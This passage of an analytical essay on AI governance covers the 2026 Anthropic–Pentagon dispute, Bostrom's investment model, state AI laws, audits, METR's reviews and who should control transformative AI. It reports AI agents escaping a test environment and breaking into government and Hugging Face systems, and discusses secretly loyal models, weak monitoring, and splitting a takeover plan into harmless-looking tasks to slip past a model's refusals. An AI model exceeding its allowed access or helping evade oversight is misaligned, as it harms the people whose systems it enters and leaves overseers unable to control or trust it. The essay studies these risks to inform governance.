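These cases probably overstate how long a typical abuse stays hidden, because they are famous partly for lasting so long. But the table cannot include undiscovered abuses. Even the shortest delay before discovery would be far too long for an AI project that could get years ahead of everyone else within months.

The investigations led Congress to set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, to create a secret court to approve national-security wiretaps inside the country. Despite these reforms, the next major case took years to come out. In 2001 the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Newspapers reported parts of the agency's activities in 2005 and 2006, but the public first saw a court order for the phone records in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked it. A federal appeals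 court ruled in 2015 that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme.

The secret court had been approving the collection of phone records since 2006. This is a serious problem for the proposal that AI should simply obey the law. If an agency had asked a law-abiding model to analyse those records in 2010, the model could have checked and found a valid court order.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

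A dispute in 2026 tested whether a private supplier could limit how the government used its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 for work including intelligence analysis and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets without a human decision.

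The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

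On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

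The department held that elected leaders and their appointees should make military decisions without needing a company's permission. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, called its request "simple" and "commonsense" and said the restrictions could jeopardise critical operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. This concern is reasonable, because a company that could decide which military operations its AI supports would itself have a dangerous amount of power.

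Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

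On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

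The two rulings also differ on how much control Anthropic has over Claude once the government is using it. Judge Lin noted that the company cannot change a deployed model, shut it down or read the department's prompts. The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Both points can be true, since a model may refuse because of its training even if its builder no longer has access to it.

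The case shows how little a contract can do to restrain officials. Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them nor see what the department did with Claude. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had in mind technically enforced terms instead. But a supplier that built such limits into its model might lose the contract, because the appeals court's ruling allows the department to exclude a product over restrictions trained into it. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would therefore be safer in a statute than in one company's training methods.

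The department also found other suppliers quickly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that by 1 May it had agreements to put technology from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had learned from the dispute that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". The companies in the announcement had accepted "any lawful use", according to a *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald. Having several suppliers protected the department if one company refused, but it gave citizens no protection from the department, which could choose the companies that agreed.

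The courts provided a real but incomplete check. Within six months of the ban, one judge had made the government produce its evidence, found that it rested mainly on a four-page memorandum, and blocked the broadest penalties. The appeals court was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. At the May hearing, two of its judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

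Anthropic could sue because it was an independent company and the penalties were public. In a single state project, the same disagreement might have been a classified argument between a manager and a minister. Companies may also become less willing to refuse Pentagon demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for such refusals.

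### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Claude was already on classified networks as part of Maven, a military toolkit from Palantir.

Maven reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

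A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to say no. One team checking all thousand targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, so its approval would have meant very little. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target. The published figures do not show which is closer to what happened, or how often anyone rejected a target.

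These reports contain no evidence that officials used Maven to gain power for themselves. The case is relevant because hardly anyone outside the armed forces could check how they had used Maven. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

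## Private development under outside checks

Most frontier AI development is closed-source work by private companies, which laws, investors, auditors and employees restrain to some extent. Some people would rather strengthen these restraints than publish the models or hand the companies to the state.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a hypothetical American company, AGI Corp, that sells its shares on the stock market. People, pension funds and governments worldwide may buy them. Even rival powers such as China may invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Another version has several such companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the two. He thinks today's industry already roughly fits the model, so supporting the model may mostly mean resisting proposals such as nationalisation.

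The US government would set safety standards. It could forbid a product, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met the standards. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Governments can break promises, so AGI Corp would also make itself hard to seize. It could put data centres and copies of the weights in other countries, and give foreign governments a way to shut down the American data centres. For example, nine countries could each send the data centres a regular signed message, and the machines would run only while messages kept arriving from at least four of them. Stopping the machines would then take any six of the countries acting together.

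Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the company too, because politicians and wealthy people who held shares would lose money if the government seized it. He also argues that wide ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. The national project scores about 0.96, even if all Americans have an equal say in it. Worldwide share ownership scores only a little better, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

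A share of the profits does not necessarily bring a share of control. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and says that founders and other key parties could receive the top class. If the company issued only the lowest and highest classes, and a fraction *c* of all shares belonged to the highest, its holders would outvote everyone else once

1,000*c* > 1 − *c*.

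Founders could hold a majority of the votes with just under 0.1% of the shares, and two-thirds with 0.2%. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but builders could legally take investors' money without their interference.

A stock market listing would also restrain builders, by exposing their company to disclosure rules, whistleblower provisions, activist investors and lawsuits. Bostrom lists these among the reasons for AI companies to stay private. Anthropic has begun to accept these constraints. By late October 2026 it had filed for a public sale of shares, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

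### What a double veto would prevent

In a government project, officials can go ahead with a plan on their own. Bostrom argues that his model creates a "dual veto", because a plan would need the agreement of both the company and the government. Suppose each has a 10% chance of agreeing to some serious misuse. The chance that both agree is 1% if they decide independently, but still 10% if they always make the same decision. The real figure is probably in between, because a company that needs contracts, permits and protection from competitors has good reason to please the government.

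Neither side can veto what it does not know about. Officials could forbid AGI Corp from selling a dangerous product, but they could not forbid a secret loyalty or stop executives from misusing a model that was used only inside the company.

The company's veto also depends on the government having no other supplier, and the Pentagon had plenty when Anthropic refused its terms. Bostrom recognises that if one company declines to make a harmful product, a competitor may make it, so he thinks people who want companies to have real influence should prefer one company or very few. But Davidson's proposal for companies to check one another's models for secret loyalties needs several independent companies. A single AGI Corp would have a stronger veto over the government, but fewer outsiders would be able to examine its models.

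Protecting a private company from seizure also weakens a check on its power. Forethought considered such a company unlikely to dominate the world partly because its own government could take it over first. Under Bostrom's proposal, the government could still halt the company's work by regulation, but it would have promised not to take control. He doubts that regulators could keep up if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials who work inside the company, and accepts that much would then depend on the values and competence of a few people.

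### Criticisms and Bostrom's replies

Some critics think the model would not work, because governments cannot credibly promise to leave such a valuable company alone. China restricts foreign investment and tightly controls its companies, and the United States might break its word too. Bostrom replies that this is a reason to doubt that anyone will adopt the model, not to think it undesirable. He adds that investors still buy American bonds, so they must expect the country to honour its commitments. That is weak evidence about AGI, because a government that defaults on its bonds will find it harder to borrow, while one that seized a company on the verge of dominating the world might no longer need to.

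Others object that the model has no specific remedy for AI that escapes control or for people who misuse it, changes little about the present situation, and does not lead towards a pause in development. Bostrom answers that governments can add most of what is missing, though a pause would need a separate proposal. His answer is fair, but it means that protection from builders would have to come mainly from the added rules rather than the ownership structure.

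The third criticism, from Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, is that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that society doesn't tax people for raising that risk now, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives it gave them. He thinks praise and blame are more suitable. He would accept higher taxes on AI companies, but not taxes close to 100%.

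Critics also warn that executives might use the company for their own ends. Bostrom points out that government officials, heads of university departments and directors of charities do this too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. They can point to founders whose special shares prevent anyone from voting them out. But government officials can also be hard to remove, and they control armies.

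### Who examines what

Companies and governments have already set up or proposed several checks that do not depend on Bostrom's plan.

| Check | Who examines what | Who learns the result | How builders could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | The company assesses its own models | The public reads the framework; state officials receive the incident reports | Leave loyalty to builders out of the framework |
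| Audits | Outside experts examine the company's safety work | The company's board, and sometimes the public | Limit what the auditors see or publish |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees report what they notice at work | Managers, regulators or prosecutors | Keep the evidence from staff, or give their work to AI |
| Limits on executives' access | Colleagues approve and record uses of powerful models | Security staff, and directors if someone tells them | Demand an exemption, or control the records |
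| Rules trained into the model | The model refuses certain requests | The person who made the request, and anyone who reads the logs | Retrain the model, or give it false information |

### What the state laws count as a danger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The public will see only anonymized summaries of those reports.

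New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires them to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A fine that small would do little to deter builders hoping to take over an industry or a government.

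The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model that is secretly loyal to its developer may do none of these things. It stays under the developer's control, and it could help an executive gain influence over an election or a ministry without physically harming anyone. The law also counts some unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical incident, but an executive's access is usually authorised.

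SB 53 comes closer to addressing misuse by a model's own builders where it requires companies to explain how they manage risks from using their models internally and how they prevent people inside or outside the company from tampering with unreleased weights. These requirements could expose a rogue employee, but they protect less against executives who can authorise such changes.

Companies also have some freedom to decide what they promise. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that a framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy contained nothing binding about internal use. He also objected to a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He pointed out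 that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version.

Incident reports depend on the company noticing an incident and admitting it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes two cases from 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into government systems. In one, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that agents had entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. In the other, OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published days later. Both break-ins were accidents, and builders who had tampered with a model on purpose would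 have a much stronger reason to stay silent.

### Auditors and the people they report to

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which makes large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, they can find broken promises but not dangers that the framework leaves out. To check whether a model is loyal to its builders, they would have to test how it treats the company's executives and examine the records of its final training. Even then they could miss a well-hidden loyalty, because the tools for finding one are still unreliable.

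The national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Görgen, it is only "morally binding". It encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor is supposed to report to an independent committee, but according to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, that just means the company's own directors. The findings do not go to any public authority, and none can punish a company over them.

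A board can help if a chief executive is acting alone, because it can dismiss that person. But Bostrom notes that a few people hold controlling stakes in Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Auditors who suspected a controlling shareholder would have to report to directors whom that shareholder could replace.

The accord has since become slightly more specific. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The parts of the accord that Görgen describes deal with unintended intrusions and do not mention a model's loyalty to its makers.

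### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had more access to a frontier company than most outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to 15 July, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In the report, a model is misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would consider something that influences its output unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's published principles.

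Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples left out of the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

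The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages from their review or stopped its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions. This counts in the company's favour, since the review was unflattering, but a company with something to hide could have used the same powers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the possibility that someone might deliberately make a model misaligned in less than a page. Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be difficult to plant without detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe because people generally act in their own interest. The second argument is reassuring about people who want to do damage, but not about an executive who secretly makes a model loyal to them. That executive would be acting in their own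 interest and might not expect a catastrophe.

The report also revealed that Anthropic had a stronger model, known as Model 2, that it did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Sole use of a better model is a mild form of exclusive access, and outsiders knew about it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

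Mowshowitz also questioned Anthropic's claim that it would notice seriously misaligned behaviour. In one of the company's evaluations, its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the troubles at OpenAI prompted it to check its old records. An insider who knew how the monitoring worked would probably be harder to catch than a model making no special effort to hide.

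### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Access to the training process is especially useful for detecting whether a model is loyal to its builders, because evaluators could see who had asked for a change.

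Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its competitors. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), it announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. They also received company computers and workspace, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

METR published two further reviews on 5 November, after seeing extensive private data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself.

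The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, but readers cannot check it. Under the new terms, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence, so the company could not present an incomplete review as complete.

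*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection about staff is hard to answer. If the six evaluators each read 100 transcripts every working day and did nothing else, they would read 3,000 a week, or 3% of those that Anthropic's automated monitors flag. Gyges is also right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, but the public would find out, and removing the evaluators would itself be a warning if someone with legal power took notice.

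Companies can also restrict an inquiry without ending it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI gave information about the incident to the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit and that the incident was larger than the company had admitted.

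### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

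*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

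OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

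Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may dismiss people who give away its secrets, and an evaluator's access to a company does not entitle every employee to share whatever they like. But either way, the case may discourage other employees, because someone who suspected an executive of tampering with a model would now have to wonder which conversations with an auditor could get them fired.

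California's SB 53 gives such a person only limited help. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report certain dangers and violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not clearly cover conversations with METR, because METR is a private organisation.

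The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so an engineer who discovered that a model favoured the chief executive might have to show that this endangered public health or safety. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct to the government, but giving a model such a preference may not be illegal. Legislators could fix this by adding concealed loyalties to the list of dangers that employees may report.

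The three researchers' concerns were about safety and monitoring, and they did not accuse OpenAI's leaders of making a model loyal to themselves. But monitoring a model would also help people find a hidden loyalty, so a company that discouraged work on monitoring would also weaken protection against misuse by the model's builders.

### Limits on executives' own access

The check aimed most directly at builders is for a company to make it harder for any one person to misuse its models. It could require two people from different teams to approve any change to a model's training, and it could record every use of a version without safeguards. If the records went to outside auditors as well as to the security team, executives could not quietly delete them.

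Companies already use parts of this system. An Anthropic report lists security for the company's model weights, reviews of proposed code changes, and monitoring of how staff and AI agents use models internally. Such measures can fail even if nobody intends harm. Mowshowitz notes that the same report discloses a case in which unrestricted agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. xAI said the person who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed its review process.

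These limits are harder to apply to a chief executive than to an engineer, because the security team works for the executive, who can demand an exemption. A company could require the board and an outside auditor to approve every exemption, but a controlling shareholder could replace the board. A law could prevent this by making the limits compulsory and requiring companies to report every exemption to a regulator. None of the three state laws is mainly about executives' access.

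### Models that refuse to help their makers seize power

The last check is inside the model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. It instructs Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic makes the request. The reasoning resembles Hadshar's point about coups, in that Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands whose refusal can stop a plot.

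Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These rules deal directly with misuse by builders, unlike the state laws, and are meant to prevent singular loyalty.

Outsiders can partly test whether Claude would refuse to help its own developer misuse it. They can pose as an executive who wants help rigging a board election or hiding a loyalty in the next model, and count how often Claude refuses. But people planning a real takeover would not describe it so plainly. They could divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, and a model that sees only one task at a time may be unable to detect the overall plan. They could also claim that a court had approved the work.

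Builders can also retrain the model. The constitution tells Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence of unauthorised training or of extreme misconduct by Anthropic itself. Even then, it must not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being retrained or shut down. This rule makes sense because training might accidentally give Claude bad values, which Anthropic would then need to be able to correct. But the rule would also let a dishonest executive who controlled training remove Claude's objections. A model that resisted retraining would protect better against that executive, but would be much more dangerous if its own judgement was wrong.

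A rule against power grabs needs support from people who can see the training. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-use models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anyone can test a released Claude model against the published rules. Model 2 is for internal use only, so most outsiders cannot find out whether it would refuse the same requests.

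## Who is entitled to decide what transformative AI is used for

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude criteria for recognising illegitimate power, but Anthropic wrote it without asking the people it affects. Even a company that never abused its AI would decide many questions for other people, so preventing abuse does not settle who has the right to decide them.

Suppose the founder of an AI company controls a transformative system. She is honest, understands AI better than any minister, and uses the system only to cure diseases and reduce poverty. She publishes her rules, applies them equally to everyone, and hears complaints. But nobody elected her, and nobody can remove her. Someone who cares only about preventing abuse would have little to object to while she stays in charge. Other people could still ask why she gets to decide which diseases come first or how many job losses are acceptable.

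Even if voters properly authorise a government to run an AI project, officials might then use it to spy on their opponents.

### Lazar on justified power

The philosopher Seth Lazar explains what is wrong with the founder's position. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he argues that people who exercise power through AI must use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the need for authority with a bail decision that Magistrate Smith may make and Joe may not. Joe would have no right to decide even if he were wiser than the magistrate and held a fair hearing.

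In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) judges power over others by three values: individual freedom, social equality and people's collective control over how they live together. Anyone who has such power could wrongly interfere in others' lives, stands above them, and can settle matters they should settle together. Lazar writes that "Benevolent, procedurally legitimate authoritarianism remains authoritarian". A founder's good intentions and fair procedures reduce the risk of interference, but people still have no say in who rules them.

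Lazar's real-world example is smartphone contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted to find people who had been near an infected person, but a central database of everyone's contacts would have threatened privacy. Apple and Google controlled the technology the apps needed to work well, and they chose a decentralised system that could not support human contact tracers. He thinks that even if the companies struck the right balance, democratic health authorities should have made the decision.

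The founder might claim that an emergency justifies acting without authority, such as a reckless competitor being about to finish a similar system. Lazar accepts that a grave and urgent threat can sometimes justify unaccountable power, but not if the people using it could reasonably have obtained proper authority. A founder who had a year to consult a parliament could not use this excuse. AI companies always have competitors, so a loose definition of an emergency would permanently exempt them from needing that authority.

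A sceptic could object that a baker doesn't need public authority to decide what bread to sell. Lazar replies that the need for authority grows with an institution's importance in people's lives. He thinks AI companies already govern their users by training chatbots to refuse some requests. That seems exaggerated while users can easily switch to another chatbot, but it would be much more plausible for a system that ran most of the economy.

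The builders of transformative AI might control what people do without ever giving an order. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers make every forbidden act impossible. Its residents have no laws to disobey, but the designers still decide what they can do.

### Four claims to authority

People have proposed several answers to the question of who should decide. Each combines a moral principle with a claim about AI.

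| Who should decide | Moral principle | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its builders | People may decide how to use what they make if they answer for the harm | Builders made the system and can answer for what it does |
| Elected governments | Power over people requires their authorisation | Only elected governments have that authorisation |
| Each individual | Everyone has a right to run their own life | People will need AI of their own to do so |
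| Everyone affected | People exposed to a serious danger should have a say in it | AI could endanger everyone in the world |

### Builders

Companies paid for the hardware and hired the researchers, and the law normally lets inventors decide what to do with their inventions. In Bostrom's investment model, the company chooses which products to develop, who may buy them and how customers may use them. Builders also know their systems best, and they have a reason to be careful because they may have to pay for any damage.

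However, owning something does not include a right to endanger or rule other people with it. Owning a car, for example, does not entitle someone to set the speed limit. Builders also cannot make up for the worst harms. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that full compensation is impossible if the victims are dead or the people responsible have too little money. A company worth $1 trillion could pay each of the world's 8 billion people only $125.

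Builders can reply that their customers agreed to the terms and that someone has to decide how a product behaves. Lazar accepts that companies have no neutral way to choose what information people see. The builders' reply justifies many ordinary product decisions, but it does not cover people who never became customers, such as a driver who loses a job to AI.

Customers' consent might also become less meaningful. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

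Hibbard views builders as humanity's agents, but that does not give them the right to decide what transformative AI is used for, since agents are supposed to serve the people they represent. The builders' claim to decide is best suited to private development under outside checks, because the checks help hold builders accountable for harm. The claim justifies control over a product, so it weakens as the product gives its owner more power over everyone else.

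### Elected governments

Lazar's own view most supports elected governments, because he thinks authority must come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures. Even when officials make honest mistakes, citizens who could take part in choosing those officials have less reason to complain than people who had no choice. The officials are also acting for the community, whereas the founder would be imposing her private idea of what is good for it.

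The main difficulty is that AI affects people who cannot vote for the government that controls it. An American president has no mandate from a Kenyan farmer whose livelihood an American AI system destroys. Even American voters may have chosen the president because of taxes or immigration, without intending to give the president control of transformative AI.

Defenders can answer that governments often make decisions that affect foreigners, such as setting interest rates, without losing the right to make them. A government also has at least some people's authorisation, while a company has none. Forethought thinks governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. This answer is good when a government uses AI in its own hospitals or tax offices, but poor if the government's AI could disarm other countries.

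Lazar also thinks an election is not enough. People must be able to influence the rules, find out how officials apply them, challenge abuses and, if all that fails, resist. A secret project would violate most of these conditions even under an elected president, and a president who used AI to avoid the next election would lose the authority that came from being elected.

The claim supports public control of AI, but that does not require a government-led project. A parliament with the right to decide what AI is used for could leave development to private companies and regulate them.

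### Individuals

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer a reason to spread power widely. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control of one life on average, but people lose much more by losing control of their own life than they gain by controlling someone else's. Nobody knows who will end up in charge of transformative AI, so most people have reason to want guaranteed power over their own lives.

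People might need AI of their own to keep the power to decide what transformative AI is used for. It could advise them when someone else's AI tries to persuade them, and give them expertise they could not otherwise afford. It might also help them resist a government no longer constrained by law.

The most serious objection, which Bostrom raises about openness, is that AI might make a devastating weapon cheap to build. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of building one, the expected number of builders would be eight. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think preventing this could require intensive worldwide surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Either would restrict the freedom that widespread ownership was supposed to protect.

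A more modest version of the claim avoids much of this danger. People need an adviser they can trust and legal rights that others respect, but not the ability to design a virus. A closed service with safeguards could provide the adviser, but its users would depend on the company or government that ran it and would have to trust that the adviser was not secretly loyal to someone else.

Individuals' claim to decide what transformative AI is used for supports open release if they must hold the technology themselves. If guaranteed access is enough, the claim does not favour any particular institution. In either case, people must decide some questions together. Even if everyone had the same model, they would still have to agree on whether anyone should build a more dangerous one.

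### Everyone affected

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, she shares the risk without agreeing to it. They conclude that, in fairness, she is entitled to a share of the benefits if things go well.

Giving everyone a good income could cost very little. By one estimate, if the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, it would matter most that the people in control were at least slightly generous. But a generous ruler could send people money every year without ever letting them vote.

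The argument needs something like Lazar's principle that authority comes from the people subject to power to justify a say in decisions and not just a payment. Lazar applies this to communities and does not argue for a world electorate. But if one AI project could control what happens everywhere, it is hard to see why the relevant community would stop at a national border.

A practical objection to global democracy is that no institution could consult 8 billion people quickly enough, and many governments would speak for citizens who never elected them. Forethought also thinks that a global democracy might gain little over a coalition of democracies, since going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. This is a reasonable way to measure the variety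 of moral views but a poor way to measure fairness, because each of the billions of people left out would have the same complaint however many others were included.

Supporters can reply that countries that build no AI could have a say without voting on everything. They could have a right to object, or a veto over a few decisions such as disarming other states. Bostrom suggests that charities or religious organisations could buy shares in an AI company for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide how to vote. This would give some of them influence, but how much would depend on the money these organisations could raise.

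The claim that everyone affected by transformative AI should have a say in its use supports an international project, or international control of private ones. No existing proposal fully meets this standard, since proposals like MacAskill's give the founders most of the voting power and leave out most countries. Even a vote for every living person would exclude future generations, who might be affected most.

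### Limits on whoever decides

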